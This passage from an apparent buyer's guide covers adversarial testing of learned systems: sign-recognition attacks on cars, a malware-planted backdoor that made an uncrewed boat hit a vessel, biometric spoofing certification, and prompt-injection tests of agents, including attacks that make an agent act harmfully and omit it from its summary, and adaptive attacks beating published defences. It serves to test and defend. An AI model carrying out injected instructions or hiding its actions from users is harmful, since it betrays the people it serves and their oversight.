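The low average understates the risk to a buyer of the vulnerable car, because an attacker who owned one could soon find the two patterns that work. One of those two attacks had transferred to other models in only 18.9 per cent of its inventors' tests, so this commercial product did worse than the academic models. Software tests on a substitute would have underestimated the danger to this car and overestimated the danger to the other three.

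Three runs are also very few. By the method used for the substation camera, an attack that fails three times in a row has an upper bound of 63 per cent on its success rate. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed the results, since the outcomes never varied and each approach gave the car several chances to detect the sign. Checking this would have been difficult, because testing 14 signs three times each took more than two hours per car, or about three minutes a run. At that pace, 300 attempts with a single sign would take about 15 hours, and the light would change completely during the test. The team also scored the runs by what appeared on the dashboard, so the results do not show whether a car would have braked.

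The cars had a memory for signs that earlier attacks were not designed for. The researchers showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, covered it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software typically remembers an object for less than three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

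This memory makes signs harder to hide and fake signs easier to plant. Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each with probabilities f₁ to fₘ. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work every time. To plant a fake one, it has to work only once:

chance of hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of planting = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

If an attacker has five independent chances, each with a 50 per cent success rate, an attempt to hide a sign works only 3.1 per cent of the time because all five must succeed. An attempt to plant a sign works 96.9 per cent of the time because one success is enough. A tester who averaged over all frames would report 50 per cent for both attacks.

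The same calculation changed the assessment of published attacks. One attack, designed with full knowledge of the model, hid a stop sign in an average of 56.8 per cent of frames over the last 30 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames between five and ten metres away. When the team allowed for memory, the attack's estimated success rate at normal driving speeds fell to 6.6 per cent. This estimate is rough because the formula treats each chance as independent.

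But memory can't be the whole reason the attacks failed on the real cars, because the car that the stickers fooled has this memory and the one car without it resisted all six patterns. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor and leave the other causes to later work because the manufacturers' software is closed.

They also left fake signs out of the road tests, although their analysis suggests that fake signs are a greater danger than hidden ones. For one pair of attacks from the same earlier paper, they estimated that the version that plants a sign would succeed against six academic models 64.2 per cent of the time, and the version that hides one 12.4 per cent. A buyer who pays for tests with hidden objects should ask for tests with false ones too. At the substation, enough false alarms might lead the guards to switch the camera off.

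### A poisoned model on an uncrewed boat

A trial at sea found more weaknesses in the system around the model than in how the model processed images. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) describes the trial, which tested Bauza, an experimental Royal Navy vessel operated by the University of Plymouth. A person on shore normally steers the boat over a satellite link, and an AI module takes over when the link drops. The boat then continues its mission unless the module's camera model detects any object ahead, in which case it stops until the operator reconnects.

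This operating rule determines which attacks matter. Making the model call a ship a buoy changes nothing, since the boat stops for either. To cause a collision, the attacker has to keep the model from detecting the ship at all. An attacker who only wants to stop the boat can put any floating object in front of it while the link is down, which takes no machine-learning skill. Jamming the link would also let the attacker choose when the boat relies on the model.

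The RED-AI framework from Walter and colleagues has five stages: agreeing on the scope, gathering information and building a threat model, running the attacks, reporting with remedies, and retesting after repairs. Testers rank each attack by how easy it is, what the attacker gains and what damage it causes. They can shorten the checklist for simpler systems, and should run an ordinary penetration test alongside it.

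Before attacking the model, the team reviewed how Plymouth had built it. They found known security flaws in common machine-learning libraries, most of which an update would fix. The module was missing from the station's software records, which would make later repairs easy to forget. It had no defences against adversarial inputs and relied on a single kind of sensor.

The most effective attack planted a backdoor. The team wrote malware that altered the stored training pictures and labels so that the model learned to ignore a vessel displaying a particular multicoloured pattern. They delivered the malware on a USB device that imitates a keyboard, and most of the anti-virus products they tried did not detect it. At sea, the poisoned model behaved normally until the pattern came into view, then immediately misclassified the vessel, even from a considerable distance. The paper reports that the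 boat then hit the vessel.

The team printed patterns from A4 size up to two metres by one. Larger patterns worked from further away, and bright ones worked better than marine camouflage. The sun's position affected both the attack and ordinary detection. Salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened both, so a backdoor failing in spray would not mean the boat was safe in spray.

Walter and colleagues also tried evasion, making small pixel changes that lowered the model's confidence in one boat from 0.82 to below 0.3, the threshold for reporting an object. But an attacker at sea would need to alter the camera feed as it arrived, at 60 frames a second, and anyone with that access would probably find it simpler to take over the onboard computer. They therefore rated this attack unlikely. They considered a printed patch far more likely, because an attacker can design one without seeing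 the model and then put it in place.

The evidence for the patch is weaker than that judgement suggests. The patch was added to the picture by computer and never tested at sea. Before it was added, the boat was detected with a confidence of only 0.57, in rain and poor light, so the patch had to lower the confidence by less than it would have on a clear day. The backdoor trigger did work as a physical object, but planting the backdoor required access to the training data.

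The trial also shows how to run a dangerous test. Some attacks would have been unsafe with a heavy vessel in a busy port, so the team ran them on a much smaller boat, Yellow Tin, with identical software and the throttle under manual control. But a small boat turns, stops and rolls differently from a large one, so testers who use a stand-in should repeat the harmless parts of the test on the full-size system and check that the two respond alike.

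The paper calls the framework highly effective. The team used it to find serious problems in one prototype that had no defences, but the published results don't give success rates or the number of attempts for the attacks at sea. Nobody ran a second red team without the checklist, so the trial can't show how much of the result came from the framework and how much from the people using it.

### Sandia's assessment steps

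Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons and security laboratory, has published a similar method for any system that contains a learned model. As Smith, Martinez and colleagues, in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, describe it, the assessment has eight steps:

1. Agree on the goal, the threat model and the rules for the test.
2. Assemble a team that includes experts in machine learning, in attacks on it, and in the system's own field.
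3. Collect documents and public information, and interview the developers if possible.
4. Find the places where someone could affect the model, such as data feeds, storage and configuration files.
5. Look for weaknesses and plan how to exploit them.
6. Carry out the attacks and test the model under the conditions of use.
7. Work out what each failure does to the system's job.
8. Report the findings and remedies, with a list of what the team could not assess.

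In both steps five and six, the team attacks the model, attacks the equipment and software around it, and checks how well the model performs on data like those it will process in service. The attacks on equipment and software include shortcuts that altering pixels would not test. Many systems store the trained model as a file, so an intruder on the network could replace it with another. The intruder could also change the confidence threshold at which a camera reports a person. Even without a printed pattern, raising that threshold from 30 to 99 per cent might hide nearly everyone.

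Smith's slide presentation on the method, *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components* (2023), contrasts it with ordinary testing. An ordinary tester compares the system with its requirements, whereas an assessment team looks for weaknesses even when the system meets every requirement. The slides include worksheets on which the system's owner first lists and rates the failures they fear most. The team later matches each weakness it has found to one of those failures, or adds a new one. For the substation, the owner might rate a wrong label on a parked van lowest and a setting that silences the alarm highest.

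The method requires a lot from the vendor. Smith and colleagues rate the trained model, its training data and its evaluation data as "critical" for testing adversarial attacks, meaning that the team can't test satisfactorily without them. That seems too strict for evasion attacks, since the tests on commercial cars found a real weakness without any of the three. But a team without that access can say much less about the worst an attacker could do, and almost nothing about poisoning. The last step therefore matters to a buyer, because a report that omits what the team couldn't see would make a closed product look safer than an open one.

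The paper proposes the method but reports no trial of it. The slides suggest using the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so the team should check its attacks before relying on them.

### When the input is a set of sensor readings

A water or power company may also buy an anomaly detector, a model that learns how a plant normally behaves and raises an alarm when readings depart from that pattern. An attacker who has reached the control network or tampered with a sensor sends false readings so that the damage looks like normal operation. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iranian centrifuges, played recorded normal readings back to the operators while it changed the centrifuges' speed.

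The laws of physics make such lies difficult to keep consistent. Imagine a water tank with a base of 10 square metres. Water enters at 100 cubic metres an hour and leaves at 60, so the level should rise by

(100 − 60) / 10 = 4 metres an hour

or about 6.7 centimetres a minute. An attacker who wants the tank to overflow holds the reported level at 2 metres while it fills. The flow meters still show more water entering than leaving, and the contradiction gives the attack away. If the attacker also lowers the inflow reading, the pump's power use and the pressure in the pipe may no longer match. To stay hidden, the attacker has to falsify every reading the detector compares, by amounts that agree with one another.

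The detector may still miss the attack if its designer chose the wrong comparison. Suppose it predicts the level one minute ahead, starting from the last reported level, and sounds the alarm if the error exceeds 10 centimetres. Each minute it predicts 2.067 metres and receives a reading of 2.000, an error of only 6.7 centimetres. The alarm never sounds, and a tank with a metre to spare overflows in 15 minutes. A detector that adds up the errors and sounds the alarm when the total reaches half a metre would do so after about eight minutes, leaving the operator seven minutes to close a valve.

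These tests need a different limit on the attacker from the ε used for images. The company should specify which sensors the attacker can alter, since someone who has broken into one cabinet may control four readings but not the other eighty. It should also measure how long the detector takes to raise an alarm and how much damage is done before then, because a detector can have a perfect detection rate even if every alarm comes an hour after the tank overflows.

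Recorded data are good enough to start with, but they leave out the plant's response to an attack. If a false reading shows a low tank level, the controller keeps the pump running, which changes the flow, the pressure and every later reading. Testers can capture these effects only with a simulator that responds to the controller or with a physical testbed, such as SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that researchers in Singapore built for security experiments. They should also test accidental faults. A leaking pipe or a drifting meter breaks the same physical relations as an attack does, so an operator can learn from the alarm that something is wrong, but not whether an attacker caused it.

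### Developmental and operational testing in the US military

The US military divides testing according to the decision it supports. Developmental testing begins with early designs and prototypes. Government test teams use it to measure what a system can do, find its defects and help engineers fix them. Operational testing comes later, when the service members who will use the system test it in conditions as realistic as possible. Between the two, a readiness review checks whether developmental testing has reduced the known risks enough for operational testing to begin.

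This division is harder to keep with a learned model. Its developers may train several versions before they find one that works, and each may fail where earlier ones did not. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore recommends involving testers early and testing continually. It also advises them to settle access to the data and the model in the contract, because standard wording about "data" may not cover the data used to train and test the model, and wording about "software" may not cover the model itself.

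The guidebook's main advice on adversarial conditions is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Military testers often test a system under a spread of conditions and estimate how it performs in between. This works for an aircraft, whose behaviour mostly changes smoothly. But a learned model that detects people in camera images at 10, 20 and 30 metres may miss them at 17 for no obvious reason. The Department of Defense suggests looking for these failures by red teaming in sequence, using each result to guide the next test. Tools can automate the search, but they need a simulated environment that the department has approved for the purpose.

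Such failures are also hard to repeat. If a tiny change in the input can reverse a model's answer, a second run in slightly different light may not reproduce the failure. Testers should save the exact frames the model received, because if they record only "person at 17 metres, no alarm", they may never see the failure again.

The guidebook also distinguishes a model's robustness from that of the system around it. One way to protect the system is *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor tracks the learned model and hands control to a simpler, more dependable alternative when the model seems unreliable. Testers have to check that the monitor detects problems in time, that the switch works in both directions, and that the alternative can do the job. If the alternative is a person, testers also have to check for tiredness and slow reactions.

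An attacker can also target the monitor. Fooling both the model and the monitor defeats the safeguard, and triggering the monitor repeatedly keeps the system in its weaker mode. Bauza has a crude version of the second weakness, since anything in front of its camera stops it. A thorough test should try both attacks and measure how well the system does its job in the weaker mode.

At the readiness review, officials will want to know whether the system has behaved in unexpected ways, whether small changes in conditions made it perform much worse, and whether its users can notice and stop harmful behaviour. Under Directive 3000.09, before formal development of an autonomous weapon starts, officials must check that its test plans allow for an adversary. An AI system should therefore have been tested against attacks before it reaches operational testing.

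This work needs people who can attack a sensor, a radio link and a model in the same exercise. DARPA, the department's research agency, set up its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build such a red team and the tools it needs. The programme covers the complete battlefield system as troops would use it, so it extends adversarial testing into the operational stage. Civilian buyers can copy the arrangement on a small scale by having penetration testers and model testers plan one attack together, instead of commissioning separate tests and reports.

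## Spoofing tests for face and fingerprint systems

A bank buying software to check new customers' faces, or an employer buying fingerprint readers, can start from an existing trial, whereas a power company has to design its own for a perimeter camera. The biometrics industry has standard measures of how well a product resists deliberate deception, independent laboratories that run the tests, and certificates for products that pass.

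Spoofing tests cover *presentation attacks*, in which someone puts a fake in front of the sensor. A fraudster might hold a printed photograph up to a phone camera, wear a mask of another person's face, or press a gelatin finger onto a reader. Vendors try to catch these fakes with *presentation attack detection*, which they often call liveness detection. Passive products examine an ordinary picture or video, while active ones require the user to do something, such as blink or move their head.

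### How a laboratory runs the test

The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023) describe how to run and report these tests in a standard numbered 30107-3, which also classifies the known attacks. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) turn this into a procedure with pass marks. The alliance is an industry group that certifies sign-in and identity-check products, and its laboratories work like this:

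1. The laboratory chooses 14 types of fake. A type covers everything made by one method, so two recipes for gelatin fingers count as two types.
2. It enrols 15 volunteers and makes one fake of each type for each person, 210 in all.
3. It checks that the fakes are good enough, for example by trying them on another system that has no spoof detection.
4. It presents each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in total.

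The vendor sets the product's sensitivity before the test and can't change it during the test. Step 3 serves the same purpose as trying a software attack on an undefended model. If a gelatin finger has no legible print, a fingerprint reader's refusal to accept it doesn't show that the reader can detect fakes.

The results can include three error rates with similar names:

- The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that the spoof detector takes for a real person.
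- The *impostor attack presentation accept rate* (IAPAR) is the share of attacks of one type that the complete system accepts as the victim.
- The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that the spoof detector takes for attacks.

APCER and IAPAR can differ a lot. Suppose 12 of 100 masks get past the spoof detector, but five of those don't look enough like the victim to fool the face-matching software. The APCER is 12 per cent and the IAPAR is 7 per cent. iBeta (2022), a testing laboratory, describes FIDO certification as full-system testing, so a buyer shouldn't compare a FIDO result with another vendor's APCER.

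A buyer needs the figures for genuine users as well as those for attacks. According to the vendor ID R&D, the 2023 edition of the standard made it mandatory to report a combined figure, which adds the IAPAR (the share of attacks accepted) to the share of genuine users rejected. This discourages vendors from tuning a product for the test, but very different products can have the same total. One might accept 1 per cent of attacks and reject 7 per cent of genuine users, and another the reverse. A bank with a serious fraud problem would probably want the first, and a gym the second.

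### Why the worst type matters more than the average

Suppose a laboratory tests six types of fake with 100 presentations each. Twelve attacks succeed, all of them with silicone masks.

pooled rate = 12 / 600 = 2%

rate for the worst type = 12 / 100 = 12%

As with the camera disguises, the pooled rate holds only for an attacker who picks a method at random. A fraudster who has practised at home will use the mask. In five independent tries, the mask has a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.88⁵) of working at least once, whereas a 2 per cent rate would suggest only 10 per cent. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) notes that attackers in online identity checks work in private, at little cost, and can keep trying.

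A laboratory can also easily lower a pooled rate without the product getting any better. If it adds six kinds of paper print that never fool the system, the rate halves to 1 per cent, but the masks still fool the system as often as before.

The success rate for the worst attack type can overstate the danger if that type is expensive to produce. A criminal who wants to open a thousand accounts is unlikely to commission a thousand silicone masks. The buyer should ask for the rate for every type and compare these rates with its threat model. The five types that never worked were each tried only 100 times, so the upper bound on each one's success rate is still about 3 per cent.

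### What the FIDO thresholds and levels mean

The FIDO Alliance sets two pass marks for sign-in devices. Each type of fake may succeed in at most 15 per cent of attempts (22 of 150) for the lower certificate and 7 per cent (10 of 150) for the higher one. Products that check faces for remote identity verification must limit each type of fake to a 7 per cent success rate and all types combined to 4 per cent (84 of 2,100 attempts).

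The product with the silicone-mask problem would fail the per-type limit, although its pooled rate is only half the overall limit. A product that accepted ten fakes of every type would pass the per-type limit but fail the overall one, with 140 fakes accepted in total.

These limits are fairly generous. The FIDO Alliance caps remote identity checks at five transactions per user, and if a type of fake works 7 per cent of the time, five independent tries give the attacker a 30 per cent chance of getting through. The limit also applies to the rate observed in testing, and the true rate may be higher. Ten successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 11 per cent, or more if repeated tries with one fake tend to give the same result. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limits so that they don't fail by bad luck, but a buyer can't tell from the certificate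 alone how far below a product came.

The alliance sorts the attacks themselves into three levels:

| Level | Time and skill | Face | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under a day, no expertise | Printed photograph, or a photograph on a phone screen | Paper printout, or reuse of a print left on the reader |
| B | Under a week, some proficiency | Paper mask, or video with movement and blinking | Finger made of gelatin or silicone |
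| C | Over a week, expert | Silicone or theatrical mask | 3D-printed finger |

Laboratories test six types of spoof from Level A and eight from Level B. They don't test Level C, so a certified face recognition system may never have been tested against a silicone mask.

The certificates have levels of their own, which are easy to misread. A sign-in product at "BioLevel 2" was tested against the same 14 types of fake as one at "BioLevel 1" but had to meet a stricter pass mark. A plus sign after the number means that the test of ordinary recognition had 245 volunteers instead of 25. The spoofing test had 15 volunteers with or without the plus sign. For remote identity checks, both certificate levels have the same spoofing limits.

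Certificates also cover the *false accept rate*, the share of other people whom the system accepts as the enrolled user. It can be as low as one in 10,000, but it is measured with people who show their own faces or fingers, and the FIDO Alliance warns that it gives no information about a dedicated attack. The requirements are also inconsistent about this rate. For a BioLevel 2 product, the table allows 1 per cent and the text allows one in 10,000. A buyer can resolve this by asking the vendor for the laboratory's report, and should do so before signing because only the vendor may pass it on to customers.

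### How much products differ

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's tests of passive spoof-detection software on ordinary two-dimensional images. The trade outlet Biometric Update puts the number of algorithms at 82. Its article *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test* reports that the algorithm ID R&D submitted had an APCER near zero on printed photographs and screen replays.

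Silicone masks were much harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* reports that only three algorithms kept rejections of genuine users below 5 per cent in that part of the test, based on an announcement by a vendor of one of the three. Both results come from companies with a commercial interest, but together they suggest that a system's success against photographs is a poor guide to its performance against masks.

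The US Department of Homeland Security has run two rounds of tests on remote identity checks at a facility in Maryland. The first used 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks to test 21 products, six active and 15 passive. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* gives a median error rate of 2 per cent on screen and print attacks, but one product's rate was 88 per cent. Four products stopped every attack.

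The active products accepted between 41 and 94 per cent of genuine users. They made errors with 9 per cent of those aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent of those aged 46 and over. The median passive product made no errors with genuine users, but the worst accepted only 62 per cent.

In the second round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, eight of 12 passive products met the department's minimum standard for genuine users, but only one met it for attacks. That product, from Paravision, had an APCER of 1.7 per cent and a BPCER below 0.5 per cent. Three of the six active products met the standard for attacks. One of these let no attacks through but narrowly missed the 5 per cent BPCER standard for genuine users. Another, from Idemia, met every standard but took an average of 23 seconds, compared with 2.3 for Paravision's software. These figures come from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric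 liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

A product that passes a test in office light can fail it in near-darkness. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive products on 634 volunteers with three models of phone. The vendors had set their products to reject 1 per cent of genuine users, and the researchers passed a product if it rejected fewer than 3 per cent of genuine users on its worst phone. Seven products passed in office light with staff guiding the volunteers, four passed when an app took the picture automatically, and one passed in near-darkness.

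One product rejected nobody in office light, but in near-darkness it rejected 66 per cent of users with an iPhone 14 and 4 per cent of those with a Samsung Galaxy S22. For a typical product, the researchers' statistical model predicts 14 rejections per 1,000 genuine users in office light, 28 with automatic capture and 54 in near-darkness.

The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether poor light helps a fraudster directly. Howard and colleagues point to an indirect effect. Nearly everyone who uses these systems is genuine, so if many users complain, the owner may make the detector less strict, which lets more attacks through in good light as well. A bank that accepts a product on one setting and later relaxes it is no longer using the configuration it tested.

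### The rest of the identity check

A bank's check usually examines the identity document, compares the selfie with the photograph on it, and looks for spoofing. Errors accumulate across these three steps, so if each one independently accepts 95 per cent of genuine customers, the whole check accepts 0.95³, or 86 per cent. A Homeland Security official said that of more than 3,000 combinations of products, only 5 per cent correctly verified at least 90 per cent of legitimate users (Biometric Update, *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*).

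A fraudster can also bypass the spoof detector by using a forged driving licence that carries their own photograph and showing the camera their own living face, which matches. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, none of the seven document-checking products in the second round of tests was robust. Presentation tests also leave out morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces. Border officers can train to spot these.

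### What a certificate leaves out

FIDO laboratories send the vendor the recipes for the fakes "well in advance of testing". This helps make tests fair and repeatable, but it also lets the vendor prepare for those materials, so the product may do worse against a new kind of silicone or a sharper phone screen.

The FIDO Alliance limits the problem in two ways. It has laboratories tailor four of the eight Level B types to the product's technology, and it updates the list, adding deepfake video in 2023. It also expects to re-rate attacks as knowledge of how to carry them out spreads. A buyer should therefore check a certificate's date and which version of the requirements the laboratory used.

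Each certificate identifies the test environment, but laboratories don't have to test in surroundings that only increase rejections of genuine users. They might therefore skip the dim rooms where most of the products in the lighting study failed.

The most serious omission is the *injection attack*, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a recorded or generated video into the software. A bank can't guard the connection in a remote identity check the way a power company can guard the cable between its camera and its model, because the attacker owns the phone. The rewards can be large, as in the $77 million fraud against a Chinese tax office's face check.

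A presentation test can't reveal a weakness to injection attacks, because the attacker doesn't present anything to the camera. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device. ISO/IEC 19989, another standard that the FIDO Alliance quotes, leaves most attacks further inside the system to general IT security evaluation. The FIDO Alliance requires vendors of remote face checks to document their protection against injection. Laboratories must verify the documentation but don't have to attempt an attack. The Alliance says later versions of its requirements may include penetration testing. It takes its definition of injection attack detection from a document by CEN, a European standards body, and lists that document as unpublished.

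Vendors can make injection harder with a challenge that the attacker can't predict. The app might flash colours onto the user's face in a random order, or ask the user to say an unannounced phrase. A recording made earlier won't contain the right response. The challenge protects less well against an attacker whose software can generate the response during the check. A bank should pay for a separate test in which the testers control the phone and inject both recorded and live deepfake video.

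### What buyers of other systems can copy

Much of this method would work for the substation camera, whose robustness claim already sets a separate limit for each attack method. The power company could treat crawling, a sheet of cardboard, a bright torch and a printed board as four types of attack, and have 15 people approach the fence ten times using each one. At three minutes each, the 600 attempts would take 30 hours.

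The certificate is harder to copy in other fields because it depends on a short list of attacks that changes slowly. A face check does much the same job for every bank, and two laboratories can follow the same recipe for a paper mask. Malware attackers, however, can write a new variant every day. If a laboratory sent a malware detector's vendor 14 malicious files in advance, the vendor could block those 14 files, and a zero in every row of the report would be almost no evidence that the detector stops other malware.

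Testers of such products have to keep some of their attacks secret and replace them often. Biometric testers already do this with their test images. Howard and colleagues recommend new or withheld images because developers can train on public ones. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check that two vendors faced equally difficult tests, and being able to check this is one of the main attractions of a certificate.

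Testing at scale is also expensive and needs specialised expertise, according to SAIC (2026), the contractor whose laboratory ran the lighting study. SAIC has an interest in saying so, but making 210 fakes and presenting them 2,100 times is clearly a lot of work. A vendor of face checks can spread that cost over all its customers, whereas a trial at one substation fence may be useful only to the substation's owner.

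## Testing language models and agents for hostile instructions

A language model is a program that reads and writes text. An attacker can phrase a hostile request to it in endless ways and needs no materials to make one, so nobody can draw up a list of attacks like the list of 14 fakes that a spoofing laboratory can work from.

### How text becomes an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single piece of text. If a power company asks a model to summarise a contractor's report on a transformer, and the report contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may carry it out. This is called *prompt injection*. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which come from the person using the model, from indirect ones, which reach it through a document, web page or message. In an indirect attack, the user is usually the victim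 and may never see the hostile text.

An attack can do much more damage if the model is part of an *agent*, a system that can use tools such as an e-mail account or a work-order database. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls an indirect attack on such a system agent hijacking. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, treats hijacking as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system doesn't separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Programmers can protect a database by sending commands and data separately, but current agents generally have to combine the two.

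### What replaces the limit on changes

A limit like ε makes little sense for a report. Deleting "not" from "do not open the breaker" removes one short word and reverses the meaning, while ten extra pages of meter readings may change nothing. The attacker can also write the whole report, so there is no original for it to resemble. The testers need four other things:

- a task, which is the legitimate job the agent should do
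- a hostile goal, which is a particular action the attacker wants
- the attacker's budget, including what they can write, what they know, and how many tries they get
- a measure of whether the harmful action happened

The safest way to measure whether an attack succeeded is to check a record of what the agent did, such as a new entry in the work-order database. Testers often ask another language model to judge the result because it's quicker, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) warns that attacks can fool the judge too. In one of the paper's experiments, an automated attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, so the score no longer measured how well the defence worked.

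### A test of a work-order agent

Suppose the power company's agent summarises maintenance reports for a supervisor and can open work orders. The attacker works for a contractor, can write anything in a report, and has practised on the same product. Vassilev and colleagues sort the harm from indirect injection into loss of availability, integrity and privacy. These categories suggest attacker goals to test, such as making the agent stop processing reports, open an order to take a healthy breaker out of service, or copy another contractor's prices into an order the attacker can read.

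The testers use a copy of the system in which work orders go nowhere. All the figures here are invented.

The testers start with 200 ordinary reports. The agent summarises 184 correctly and opens the right orders for them, a benign success rate of 92 per cent. Ten of the 16 failures are false refusals, in which the agent rejects a harmless report as an attack. All ten come from the 50 reports that contain sentences such as "isolate the pump before removing the cover", which engineers routinely write. The false refusal rate is 5 per cent overall but 20 per cent for these reports. A test that used only reports of meter readings would have found no false refusals.

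The testers next run 50 attack cases, each combining a report with a hostile goal. The attack succeeds on the first try in two cases, or 4 per cent. When the testers allow 20 tries per case, it succeeds at least once in 11 cases, or 22 per cent. If every try had an independent 4 per cent chance, the figure would be 56 per cent, so the agent probably resists some goals almost every time and is weak against a few. Repeating an unchanged attack is worthwhile because a language model can give different answers to the same text.

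The vendor then offers a filter that blocks suspicious reports before the agent reads them:

| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reports handled correctly | 184 of 200 (92%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| False refusals | 10 of 200 (5%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| Attack cases lost on the first try | 2 of 50 (4%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Attack cases lost within 20 tries | 11 of 50 (22%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |

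If the company receives 1,000 reports a month, its staff will have to read about 90 more by hand because of the filter. Whether that's worthwhile depends on which attacks the filter stops. The company might tolerate six needless inspections but not one order to disconnect a healthy breaker. It could also limit the agent to drafting such orders and require the supervisor to approve them. The testers would then have to check what the supervisor sees, since a hijacked agent could describe the order as routine.

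### How CAISI tested for agent hijacking

CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a free framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each case, the agent gets a legitimate task, and the data it reads contains an attack meant to make it carry out a malicious one.

The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on a random selection of the office tasks and measuring them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the buyer's installation. A buyer who had only rerun the old attacks would have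 seen a big improvement over the previous version of the model and missed the weakness.

In another experiment, CAISI gave the agent five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57 per cent with one try and 80 per cent when the testers tried each attack 25 times. This average combined very different harms, from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attack that made the agent download and run a malicious script was serious and often succeeded, so CAISI recommends looking at each task separately. The model is now old and its rates are a poor guide to current products, but a buyer can still copy the method. CAISI has also published its corrected and extended version of AgentDojo.

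### A public contest

A few testers can miss an attack that a crowd would find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the contest, and employees of some of those companies co-wrote the paper.

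An attack usually had to cause a harmful action and also keep it out of the agent's final answer, which is a sensible requirement because a busy user may read only that answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an e-mail about an important deadline as read and omit it from its summary. Contestants succeeded against every model, 8,648 times in all, or in about 3 per cent of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

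Opus 4.5 had a low rate, but contestants still beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. They beat Gemini in all 37. The rates also exclude most attempts in which the model took the harmful action but its answer revealed it. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. If a hijacked agent sends a crew to disconnect a breaker, an operator may read about it in the agent's summary too late to stop them.

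Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. But the rates average over beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker could do better. The contest also allowed only one turn with the agent, so it did not test attacks that develop over a longer conversation.

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor could therefore make a fairly strong model look almost perfect by testing it with attacks collected from weak ones, so the buyer should ask where the attacks came from.

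One family of attacks, which differed by only a few words, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Buying the most capable model is not a reliable defence either. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that more capable models were not consistently more robust, and recommends red-teaming competitions particularly for models that already resist known attacks.

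### Published defences under adaptive attack

Vendors also sell defences to put around a model. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them. Attacks adapted to each defence raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of them, much as adaptive attacks had broken defended image classifiers.

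Some of the defences aimed to stop prompt injection and others to stop *jailbreaks*, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. The team's main automated attack on injection defences used a language model to write a hostile text, observed what the agent did, and revised the most promising texts, with up to 800 tries per case. These are the results for seven defences on AgentDojo, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model:

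| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
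| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its actions) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

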